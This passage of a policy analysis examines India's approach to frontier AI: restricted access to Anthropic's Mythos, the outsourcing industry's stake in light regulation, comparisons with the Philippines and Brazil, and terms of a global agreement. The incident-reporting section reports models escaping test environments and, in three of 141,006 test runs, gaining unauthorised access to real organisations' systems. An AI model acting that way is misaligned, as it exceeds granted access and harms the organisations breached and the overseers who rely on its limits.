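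It is unclear which Indian companies obtained Mythos Preview in June, as Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* describes them only as a small number of undisclosed organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws before attackers do. The Reserve Bank may not have known either, since its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said it would coordinate with other regulators once details of the companies taking part emerged. He also said the bank was fully equipped to handle threats from Mythos (Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*).

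CERT-In waited much longer. It got Mythos about seven months after Anthropic announced the model, following what Krishnan described as a formal process.

### What a cutoff costs

A country without the best model for finding software flaws still gets some of the benefit when others use it. If an American company finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, the fix reaches Indian users too. Software that only India uses, such as the systems behind Aadhaar and UPI, does not benefit in this way, because foreign companies have little reason to test it and India would be reluctant to share the code. For these systems, CERT-In needs a capable model of its own or permission to use someone else's.

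The delay was probably not disastrous. CERT-In had substitutes that could do much of the work, and the intrusions it disclosed in October exploited ordinary weaknesses. But being shut out will do more harm if attackers get models as capable as Mythos before Indian defenders do.

A ban based on nationality would especially hurt outsourcing companies. The June order covered foreign nationals "inside or outside the United States", so it would have applied to an Infosys engineer from Bengaluru working in a client's office in New Jersey. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American colleague in the same office could have kept using the model. A company with mostly Indian staff could hardly work under such a rule, whereas an American rival could assign US citizens to the job.

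The companies are also becoming more dependent on foreign AI. According to Anthropic, TCS has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. If TCS promises a client a low price because AI saves labour, it takes on the risk of losing access to the AI. Suppose it sets a price expecting a model to reduce a job from 100,000 hours to 70,000. If it then has to do all the work without the model, its labour costs will be 43% higher than planned. It could absorb this for a few weeks, but over a year it could lose money on the contract.

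### Staying close to the United States

The Indian government has responded mainly by seeking reliable access through closer ties with the United States. Krishnan, the most visible advocate of this approach, argues that a dependable supply of AI matters more than owning the technology, because the benefits come from using it across the economy, in areas such as farming, healthcare and manufacturing.

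American officials encourage this. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica at the US State Department, said at the June summit that the future of AI would "not be determined by who regulates first", according to Patel. The American government also offers to help partners build what it calls sovereign AI on American chips, cloud services and models, while keeping sensitive data in their own countries. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the offer and argues that complete independence in AI is not feasible for most countries. It recommends that they identify where they are most dependent and buy from several suppliers.

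Some people also conclude that India should avoid rules that annoy American AI companies. Krishnan did not say this in his reported remarks on access, but it is a natural reading of India's pledge to the United States. The risk of retaliation against Indian exports is a good reason to take this view seriously.

The evidence that light regulation secures access to models is much weaker. The June order was not based on how other countries regulated AI. It applied to India and also to Britain, whose government institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. When the controls ended, Fable returned worldwide, including to countries with much stricter AI laws than India's. The American government was worried about misuse, so India might improve its chances more by showing that it can keep a dangerous model secure. CERT-In's plan to use Mythos slowly, on limited data in an isolated environment, is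 a good example of this. Sensible security rules for Indian companies that want restricted models could help them get access.

### Indian and Chinese alternatives

Several Indian business leaders drew the opposite lesson from the cutoff. T.V. Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of Infosys, called for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year for AI and other advanced technology (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). According to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of Zoho, wrote that "globalization is dead" and wanted the government to ensure that Indian organisations adopted smaller Indian and Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

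Aakrit Vaish, who runs the AI venture platform Activate, planned to encourage his portfolio start-ups to rely less on a few frontier developers, according to TechCrunch's *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future*. All three men have something to gain, since Pai and Vaish invest in companies that public money might support and Zoho competes with American software companies.

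Each year, Pai's fund would cost almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. It could pay for training a leading model, but India would still need American chips and would have to keep buying new ones. The fund would therefore replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. That would be easier to manage in a crisis, because chips already in India would keep working for years, whereas a foreign developer can switch off a model within hours.

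Vembu's proposal is much cheaper and could start immediately. Nobody can withdraw a model that an Indian company has downloaded. The best open models in 2026 were Chinese and only some months behind the frontier, which is close enough for most business tasks. The Indian government has been fairly relaxed about them. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns.

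Open models also have risks. Carnegie India (2026) describes the central worry as misuse by people who remove a model's safeguards. Running a Chinese model in India keeps the data in the country but does not show whether the developer has hidden something harmful in the model. Chinese companies could also stop releasing their best models, leaving India with copies that slowly become outdated.

Outsourcing companies' customers may decide which AI models they use. An American bank might refuse to let a Chinese model process its code, wherever the model runs, and Pax Silica's emphasis on "trusted" suppliers makes such objections more likely. TCS could use DeepSeek for an Indian retailer but might need Claude or ChatGPT for its most valuable clients.

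The Indian government is trying both approaches. After the June order, it asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, while Krishnan sought assurances in Washington. This makes sense because open models are most useful as a backup. A company that uses Claude for its daily work could keep an open model tested and ready for each important contract. The backup would probably be slower and make more mistakes, but the company could keep working during another cutoff.

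## Does the IT industry explain India's stance?

The IT industry only partly explains India's stance. It helps to explain why India's AI rules are light and why officials worry about access to foreign models, but not why the government began planning a law in 2026 or why it asks so little of frontier developers. The government's hopes for economic development explain more of the policy. All the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because officials have not said that they were protecting outsourcing companies.

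### The industry explanation and its rivals

The industry explanation is that the Indian government avoids rules that would restrict access to AI models because the country's IT services companies want cheap, wide access to them. TCS and Infosys integrate and resell other companies' models, and the government counts on their exports to help pay for India's large deficit in goods trade.

*AI and India's National Interest*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, recommends a policy much like the government's. It argues that India should follow its "services-driven industrial profile" and encourage rapid adoption of AI, including open-source models that the IT industry can adapt. But this is advice, and the government may have had other reasons for its policy.

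For the industry explanation to be right, the government would have to have chosen differently if the outsourcing companies had not existed. There are at least five other reasons why it might have chosen light rules anyway:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| IT industry | Rules protect access to models and spare the companies that install them |
| Development goals | Officials promote AI for farming, health and education, as do poor countries with no outsourcing industry |
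| Thin regulatory capacity | Officials avoid duties that need expert staff to enforce, and better-staffed regulators do more |
| Distrust of regimes run by rich countries | India stays out of agreements that rich countries design |
| Alignment with the United States | Indian policy loosens and tightens along with American policy |
| No frontier labs | India regulates how people use AI, not how companies develop it |

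Several of these explanations could be true at once. Most predict light regulation, so telling them apart requires cases where their predictions differ.

### Did policy move when the industry was hurt?

Vaishnaw ruled out an AI law in April 2023, before AI had visibly reduced outsourcing revenue. That loss of revenue therefore cannot explain the original position, although a general wish to keep the industry free of regulation might.

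By late 2025 the damage was easier to see, but the government still published voluntary guidelines that November. *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI* (Patel, January 2026) described the government as rejecting a standalone AI law. IT shares then fell sharply, and the government went ahead with a summit that promoted adoption.

This steadiness fits the industry explanation, since the companies wanted help adopting AI rather than protection from it. But it fits the development explanation equally well.

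The change in July 2026 is more informative. A year of bad news for outsourcing companies had not moved the government towards a law, but Krishnan was talking about one less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

People in the industry drew different conclusions from the new models. Three days after Krishnan's remarks, Indra Chourasia, an adviser at TCS, published *Is India's Light Touch the Smartest Way to Govern AI?* Chourasia (2026) acknowledged that the models could find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves, but argued that flexible guidelines could still encourage innovation while managing risk. The article appeared under a personal byline, so it is not evidence of TCS's position.

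### Whom do the rules serve?

If the outsourcing companies had shaped the policy to suit themselves, its details should favour them over other businesses. Some do, but most of the benefits go elsewhere:

| Measure | Who gains most |
|---|---|
| Graded liability in the 2025 guidelines | Companies that install other companies' models, including IT companies |
| Rules on applications instead of models | AI developers, most of them foreign |
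| Subsidised computing power | Start-ups and researchers |
| Proposed compulsory licence for training data | Copyright owners |
| Deadlines for removing deepfakes | People shown in them, including politicians |
| Retraining and faster approvals in NITI Aayog's roadmap | IT and software companies |

India's choice to regulate applications fits poorly with the industry explanation, because outsourcing companies would benefit from testing duties on developers. Under the guidelines, if Wipro installed an American model for an Indian hospital, the health regulator would focus mainly on Wipro and the hospital. This may matter little to Wipro, because most of its clients are abroad, but Wipro probably would not have chosen this approach.

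The guidelines also leave the state room to use AI itself. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, criticised them for giving a "wide berth" to controversial uses such as facial recognition in public services. Sinha thought that deepfakes alone had been singled out for regulation, because they were politically sensitive. Both choices benefit a government that uses facial recognition and has elections to fight, but do little for an outsourcing company.

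The industry's influence is clearer in industrial policy. In its roadmap, NITI Aayog asks the government for a single window for approvals, support for research, a national AI talent mission and clearer rules on employee stock options. These requests are meant to help the industry sell AI services, and the government could grant all of them while still imposing strict tests on frontier developers.

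The lobbying record is mixed. Nasscom welcomed the guidelines but lost the copyright dispute, and the best-documented objections to the March 2024 permission rule came from start-up founders and investors. Nasscom's access to officials is weak evidence of influence, because officials who already wanted light rules would consult people who agreed with them.

Academic research has not settled whether the IT industry explains India's stance. *Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in India* (Jauch, 2026) examines how AI regulation affects work, not how the industry affects regulation. Better evidence would be drafts that changed after a meeting with Nasscom, or minutes in which officials rejected a testing duty because of its cost to exporters.

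The consultation paper could also help test whether the industry explains India's stance. If it puts duties on developers but protects companies that install their models, outsourcing companies will have gained a protection few others asked for. The industry explanation will look weaker if the paper mainly exempts start-ups.

### How well do the rivals do?

**Development goals** are the best-supported explanation for India's stance. *Astra* (2026), a white paper on AI risk in India, describes the Indian state as seeing AI primarily as a tool for national development and treating "opportunity cost as risk", so that failing to achieve a public benefit counts as a harm. An official who thinks this way will see delaying a crop-advice service as a loss to farmers, and will want good evidence of danger before doing so.

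A large outsourcing industry is not necessary for a policy like India's, since similar priorities are common in countries without one. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, found that policymakers across the continent had embraced AI as a route to economic growth and better public services. It warned of a gap between adoption and safety, which it said was not unique to Africa.

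However, development goals do not explain the lack of duties on frontier developers. Testing a new model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons would do little to delay a farming app in Odisha, because the app could run on last year's model.

**Limited regulatory capacity** explains some of that gap. The Reserve Bank and CERT-In, which have staff and legal powers, responded quickly to Mythos, while the AI Safety Institute has reported no tests of frontier models. But Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, considered coordination between regulators a more pressing risk in 2026 than enforcement capacity. Limited capacity also does little to justify omitting measures that need few resources, such as requiring developers to report intrusions to CERT-In.

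A general distrust of rich countries' regimes does not explain India's stance well, because India signed the British and Korean summit statements on severe risk and joined the US-led Pax Silica. It may still distrust particular arrangements, especially ones that deny it technology.

**Alignment with the United States** explains India's diplomacy better than its domestic policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, a requirement India did not copy. The New Delhi Declaration suited the Trump administration, and Krishnan cited the later American restrictions when he argued for rules. But according to Prokerala, the government has consistently said it will copy neither the European Union's AI Act nor the lighter approach the United States first took.

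The lack of frontier labs makes testing rules harder to enforce, because India has no domestic developer to inspect. It also makes the rules politically easier to adopt, because they would not hurt a leading Indian developer. The European Union regulates general-purpose models even though American companies build most of the leading ones, which shows that a government can regulate models built abroad. But the EU's richer market gives it more leverage than India has.

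### The Philippines and Brazil

Neither the Philippines nor Brazil has a frontier AI lab, but the Philippines depends on outsourcing, as India does, and Brazil does not. If the IT industry explained India's stance, the Philippines should take a similar one, and Brazil should be more willing to regulate AI.

Philippine outsourcing employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and contributed 7.4% of GDP, according to Ferrer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026). India's technology industry makes up a similar share of India's economy. But outsourcing employs about 3% of Filipino workers, while the technology industry employs about 1% of Indian workers, so a collapse would affect a larger share of voters in the Philippines.

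The Philippine IT services industry has responded much as India's has. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reported that Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of the industry's trade association, described a shift from adding staff to developing AI skills and more valuable services.

The Philippine government has also chosen coordination over a binding law so far. On 12 November 2026, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed an executive order that adopted a national AI framework and created a council that reports directly to him. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) lists its four areas as ethics, standards, a risk-based policy toolkit and the resources to support them. The president's spokesperson emphasised practical benefits for workers, businesses and communities, according to Europa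 Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026).

Philippine legislators have gone further on jobs. Senator Erwin Tulfo filed a bill that would make employers retrain workers before dismissing them because of AI. Employers would also have to show they had no alternative and pay more to those they dismissed (Newsbytes.PH, *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs*, 2026). Two bills in the lower house list five AI-related rights for Filipinos (Ferrer and Tupaz, *From principles to practice*, 2026). Ferrer objected that such legislation would regulate an AI economy that the Philippines does not have.

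Brazil has come closer to a general AI law. Its Senate passed a bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. In June 2026, the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote there until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), the bill was still in the lower house in November and would make AI developers pay copyright owners.

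That June, a committee of the lower house approved a separate consumer bill. It would give people the right to human review of automated decisions and to the deletion of their data, and it would require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Companies would also have to disclose when they use AI (Mann's *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (2026)).

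None of the three countries had a law devoted to frontier risk by December 2026, but they had approached the subject differently:

| Country | Main AI measures in 2025 and 2026 | Position on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary guidelines, then plans for a law | Names loss of control and cyberattacks; regulators issue cyber warnings; signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts |
| Philippines | Executive order, and bills on layoffs and rights | The reported measures focus on coordination, rights and jobs; signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts |
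| Brazil | General AI bill and consumer bill, neither yet law | The Senate's text puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul |

Systemic risk in the Brazilian bill mostly concerns serious effects on people's rights, so it differs from frontier risk. But Brazil builds no frontier models, and its Senate was still willing to put duties on developers of general-purpose models. This counts against the idea that a country without frontier labs will regulate only the use of AI.

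The two countries that depend on outsourcing have relied on softer measures than Brazil, which fits the industry explanation, but Brazil's earlier laws may also explain the difference. It already had strong laws on internet users' rights and personal data, so an AI law based on rights was a natural next step. On copyright, Brazil resembles India, where an official committee has also proposed making developers pay.

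The Philippines and India have more in common than outsourcing. Regulatory capacity is a constraint in Southeast Asia too. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) pointed out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that adoption of the region's AI guidelines depends on each government's discretion and capacity. Ties to the United States may also matter in both countries. Silvestre (2026) reported in *Marcos Jr. questions Pax Silica protests as lawmaker calls for skills training* that Marcos questioned the protests against Pax Silica in the Philippines.

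Three countries are too few to separate six explanations. The comparison can show that dependence on outsourcing does not stop politicians from proposing protection for workers, but not how much of India's policy is due to outsourcing. A bill from one senator is also much weaker evidence of a country's position than an executive order or a vote of the whole Senate.

### Why has India not tried to slow AI?

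Owners and workers have different interests, but this is only part of the answer. A company can protect its margin by doing the same work with fewer engineers, while the rest lose their jobs. But owners have also lost money as share prices fell, and they might well welcome a slowdown if someone else arranged it.

India's IT companies have good reasons not to ask for a slowdown in AI. An executive who lobbied for one would suggest to clients and investors that the company could not cope with AI. Each company is also trying to win contracts from the others by using AI better. Managers therefore compete as if AI progress could not be slowed, even though their shareholders may want it to be.

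Workers have less access to policymakers than employers, whom Nasscom represents, and few IT workers belong to unions. When TCS cut jobs in 2025, the employee groups NITES and KITU complained to labour authorities about the company. They understandably focused on TCS, because Indian labour officials can question it but can do nothing about OpenAI's next model.

The losses also draw little public pressure, probably in large part because they fall on graduates who are never hired. A graduate who never gets an offer from Infosys receives no dismissal letter, has no colleagues to organise with and may blame a weak economy or a poor interview. Tulfo's bill would not help these graduates either, because it protects people who already have jobs. Without surveys of the graduates, this explanation for the lack of pressure remains an inference.

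India cannot stop AI abroad. That is a strong reason not to slow adoption at home, but a weaker reason not to propose an international slowdown, since India would lose little by proposing one. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention such a slowdown. Officials may have thought that proposing it would annoy the United States and achieve nothing.

The best-documented explanation is that officials expect new work to replace the old, a view found throughout NITI Aayog's roadmap. In one of its forewords, Debjani Ghosh wrote that protecting existing business was essential but that growth would increasingly come from new markets. People who believe this will want to reach those markets before their competitors, and will see each improvement in AI as a reason to move faster.

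This belief may be convenient for officials who cannot prevent the losses, and NITI Aayog's own figures show a large shortfall on the current course. But it would be reasonable even for someone who expected outsourcing to shrink. Most Indians work in other industries, and the government hopes AI will improve farming, healthcare and schools for them. Officials in Delhi could find losses concentrated in Bengaluru and Hyderabad acceptable if the gains were as widespread as they expect.

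India, then, lacks interest in a slowdown mainly because its officials are optimistic about AI's benefits and doubt that India could slow it anyway. The industry's lobbying reinforces their optimism, and few voters challenge it because the losses among graduates are scattered.

### What would reverse the position?

Mass layoffs are the most obvious possibility. If the five largest IT companies cut a tenth of their staff in one year, over 100,000 people would lose their jobs, at least five times the highest estimate of job losses at TCS in 2025. Many would have home loans and families to support, and they would be concentrated in a few cities, where politicians could not easily ignore them.

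The government would probably respond to a serious jobs crisis first by protecting workers and paying for retraining. Rules on notice and severance are familiar, and India can enforce them alone. They would make dismissals slower or more expensive without affecting the pace of AI development, so even a serious crisis might not lead India to advocate restraint in frontier AI development.

A sustained fall in exports would challenge officials' optimism more directly. A 10% drop would cost India about $25 billion a year in foreign income and put pressure on the rupee. If exports fell while the companies' AI revenue was still rising, NITI Aayog would struggle to argue that new work was making up for the work lost.

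Losing access to American AI agents could have a similar effect. India tolerates rapid AI progress partly because its companies expect to sell the resulting products. If American developers kept their best agents for themselves or for American companies, Infosys would have to compete with companies using those agents without being able to sell them itself. Slower progress would then be in the interest of both its owners and its engineers.

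A cyberattack on UPI or the power grid that investigators traced to a frontier model would probably change India's policy fastest, because fear of such attacks already seems to have influenced policy more than the outsourcing industry's troubles have. An attack would strengthen the case for testing and incident reporting. Indian officials would support slowing development only if they also believed that the United States and China might agree to it.

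## What kind of global agreement on frontier AI would India accept?

India would probably accept an agreement that applied the same rules to every country, protected India's access to AI models and helped with the costs of complying. It would probably reject one that let today's leading developers carry on while permanently restricting newcomers. These are inferences from India's record in other global agreements, its diplomats' statements on AI and the likely effects of each term.

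### Lessons from nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory and never signed. It tested its own device in 1974, and supplier countries responded by restricting nuclear trade.

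India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as India and China joined. India joined in 1992. The protocol also encouraged developing countries to join by giving them ten extra years to comply and by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

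In these two cases, India rejected rules that favoured the countries already ahead and accepted common rules once others helped to pay. It also accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for everyone. India let in foreign inspectors and had destroyed its stockpile by 2009, so its concern for sovereignty does not rule out intrusive inspection.

A later nuclear deal may be the best precedent for AI. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from most of its trade restrictions after India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to international inspectors. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement could offer India roughly the same bargain, foreign technology in return for accepting inspection.

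The comparison has limits. India wanted nuclear weapons largely because China had them, and it has no frontier AI programme of similar importance to protect. The ozone fund worked partly because engineers could replace one refrigerant with another at a known cost. Nobody can say what a year's delay in AI would cost Indian farmers or hospitals, so agreeing on compensation would be much harder.

### What India says at the United Nations

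In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue among governments. India supports both but wants the panel to keep a narrow role. In June 2026 India's UN ambassador called for "strict adherence" to the panel's agreed mandate (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He said the panel should not focus solely on risks, should give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI, and should avoid "policy prescription".

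Under that last condition, the panel could report that a new model helps novices make a dangerous virus, but it could not recommend that governments require tests for this ability. Governments may trust a panel more if it sticks to evidence, but they will also find it easier to ignore.

At the first full meeting of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called the UN the appropriate place to reach consensus on AI governance. The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* quoted him as saying that for poorer countries to take part meaningfully, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps". He was probably asking for help in return for cooperation, though taken literally, his condition could postpone global rules for many years. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries,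 made the financial side of that request explicit in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, which called for commitments "backed by financing".

India has given the UN less attention in its own summit diplomacy. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticised the New Delhi Declaration for mentioning neither the UN's panel nor its Dialogue. India may have left them out to keep the United States' support.

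### BRICS and China's offer

India has endorsed more detailed principles in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. In July 2025 BRICS leaders agreed on guidelines for non-military AI. They wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance, and said every country had the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI" and to write its own rules. They also named job displacement as a risk, which the New Delhi Declaration did not mention.

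The leaders called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence. They worried mainly that a few actors might own it and make other countries dependent on them. Their statement says that humans should keep ultimate authority over AI, but its passage on general intelligence does not discuss whether the technology's owners could control it.

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted its summit that September. According to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), the leaders' declaration said AI offered "immense opportunities" for growth. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian journalist MK (2026) noted that the declaration recognised AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

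South African President Cyril Ramaphosa had proposed a stronger arrangement, with an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). The proposal also included mandatory reporting of serious incidents, stricter safeguards for more capable models, and investment in developing countries' own AI. This resembles the ozone bargain, and India could support it without appearing to side with the United States or China.

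At the summit, Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI and invited members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*. The summit declaration did not explicitly endorse either idea. China had set up the organisation in Shanghai that July, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

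India was not one of them. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, suggested security concerns and India's geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, and warned that India could lose influence by staying out. India's decision suggests that a development agenda is not enough to win its support if a rival runs the organisation. China will also chair BRICS in 2027, so India is about to lose its best position for shaping the group's view of AI.

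### The testers' network and the US–China talks

India was also missing from the main international network of government AI testers before the New Delhi summit. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Speakers quoted in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* mentioned only Kenya as a Global South member. India's absence is weak evidence of reluctance, because under the 2025 guidelines its AI Safety Institute was expected to represent the country in the network. The institute had reported no tests of frontier models, so it may have had little to contribute.

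The United States accepts technical cooperation of this kind but opposes formal global governance of AI. Brookings thought the American endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration might show some openness to voluntary agreements. The United States would oppose a binding treaty much more strongly.

The American government has been more willing to deal directly with China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they called "super intelligence", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents.

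After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

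India is not part of these talks. If an American model broke into an Indian bank, a channel between the US and China would not by itself ensure that anyone told India.

### Five possible terms

The table shows how five possible terms would affect India. The likely responses are inferences, not official positions.

| Term | Access to models | IT companies | Cost to India | Sovereignty | Likely response |
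|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Little effect | A few extra reports | Low | Little lost if CERT-In handles reports | Accept |
| Shared safety testing | Could improve for official testers | Some new work | Moderate, mainly for specialists and secure computers | Little lost | Accept |
| Tests before release | Later access to new models | Little harm if foreign rivals also wait | Low if India relies on other countries' tests | Others may decide what is safe | Accept with conditions |
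| Limits or licences for very large training runs | Slower arrival of better models | Less price pressure, but fewer new products to sell | Low now, possibly high later | Foreign control over India's future models | Reject if permanent and unequal |
| A pause | Existing models stay available | Less new price pressure | Delayed benefits from better models | Depends on length and inspections | Join, but not lead |

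### Incident reporting

Incident reporting would require developers to tell governments when a model escapes its test environment, breaks into a computer system or causes some other serious accident. India has already needed such reports, as CERT-In only learned that models had entered Indian organisations' systems because AI companies told it. MK notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside government has little chance of finding such cases without the developer's records.

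India would receive many more reports than it sent, because it has no frontier developers. Its outsourcing companies might also have to report accidents, for example if an AI agent that Wipro runs for a client entered another company's network. They already have to report cyber incidents in India within six hours, so the extra work should be small. Foreign clients might object to Indian officials learning about their security failures, but an agreement could keep their names confidential.

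The government would probably worry most about revealing weaknesses in power grids or payment systems, so it could ask for reports to go first to CERT-In, which would decide what to share with other countries. With that protection, India would very likely accept the term. It could even propose it, since South Africa has already suggested something similar and the United States and China have accepted the need for a channel between themselves.

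### Shared safety testing

Under this term, governments would agree on testing methods, share results and sometimes test a model together. UK AISI reports that the network's members agree on the need to test across languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each. Indian testers could do this work, which other members find difficult, for languages such as Marathi and Bengali.

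India would probably accept shared testing as long as it helped choose the tests and did not just supply translators. To take part, it would need specialists, secure computers and permission to use restricted models. Joining could make that permission easier to get, because Indian testers would have a recognised reason to use the models and a chance to show that they could keep them secure. The developer's government could still refuse.

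Safety rules could also create work for Indian IT companies. They already test software for foreign clients, and a bank that has to prove its AI system is safe might hire Infosys to run the tests and keep the records. Carnegie India argued in 2024 that national testing capacity could help Indian companies in international markets and counteract burdensome regulation. It also expected the private sector to support a safety institute. In June 2026 Nasscom and the UN human rights office held a consultation on practical tools such as audits and impact assessments, according to New Kerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026).

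This work would probably replace only a small part of the revenue that AI threatens. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 companies around the world each spent $100,000 a year on outside audits of their AI systems, and Indian companies won a quarter of the work:

20,000 × $100,000 × 0.25 = $500 million a year.

Nomura expected AI deflation to cost Indian IT companies 3–4% of their revenue in FY27. That is about $4.5–6 billion of the industry's $149 billion in IT services revenue, so revenue from the audits would replace roughly a tenth of one year's loss. The audit market could be much larger than this, but AI would also lower the price of audits.

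Testing frontier models themselves would bring in less revenue, because only a few companies build them. Developers might also hesitate to give an outsourcing company early access to a dangerous model, and the company's engineers could lose that access if the American government again barred foreign nationals. Auditors would also need to be independent, so if TCS installed a bank's AI system, the bank should hire someone else to audit it.

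### Tests before release

A stronger agreement would require developers to test each frontier model for dangerous abilities and block its release until they had dealt with any serious ones. India would care most about who gets the model first, because its outsourcing companies could tolerate a delay only if their American rivals had to wait too.

India would want a common release date, with earlier access only for people who test the model or repair the software flaws it finds. It would want Indian security teams to be among them. A careful release would do little for a bank in Mumbai if an American bank had used the waiting period to fix its software and the Mumbai bank had not.

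Accepting tests by a foreign institute would cost India little, but Indian officials would then depend on the institute's judgement. They might agree if they could see the results and request further tests. They would probably also want to exempt less capable models, so that Sarvam AI did not have to meet requirements designed for OpenAI. A capability threshold could exempt these models without naming any country.

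India's short-lived permission rule of 2024 shows that officials were once willing to control the release of AI models. The start-ups' reaction to it and India's recent pledge with the United States to support innovation-friendly regulation make India less likely to lead on such controls. It would probably accept a common rule that the United States also accepted, but would hesitate to press for one over American objections.

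### Limits or licences for very large training runs

Governments could cap the computing power used to train a model, or require a licence above a certain level. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, although it required only reports, not licences.

The effect on India would depend heavily on the number. Suppose the IndiaAI Mission put all 38,000 of its GPUs on one training run, and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. Reaching the threshold would take:

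10²⁶ ÷ (38,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days.

A threshold of 10²⁶ could therefore affect an ambitious Indian project today. A run of 10²⁷ would take more than two years, so a threshold at that level would not affect Indian developers until they had many more chips. In practice both runs would take longer, because many of the mission's GPUs are slower than an H100 and they are shared with other users.

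Indian officials would care whether a limit on AI training stopped India from building frontier models later, even if it did not restrict India now. If current developers kept their models and India could never build an equivalent, the agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a training threshold in place of the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. It would also conflict with the right to develop AI that BRICS leaders endorsed.

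A limit would give India's outsourcing companies longer to adapt, but they would also have to wait for better agents to sell.

India would very likely reject a permanent limit that let current leaders stay ahead. It might accept licences if the same safety conditions applied to everyone, an international body regularly reviewed the licensing threshold, and Indian researchers got computing power or access to models in return. Inspectors would need to visit large data centres in India, including American-owned ones. The 2008 nuclear deal suggests that India could agree to inspections if it valued what it received.

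### A pause

A pause would stop developers from training more capable models for a fixed period, or until they met agreed safety conditions. MK wants India to negotiate a temporary pause with the countries that have frontier developers, starting with the United States and China. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, certain capabilities would trigger more tests or a halt, and governments would review the agreement on a fixed date. MK would pair this with wider access to AI so that a pause did not preserve the American and Chinese lead. He points out that by September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had supported slowing down.

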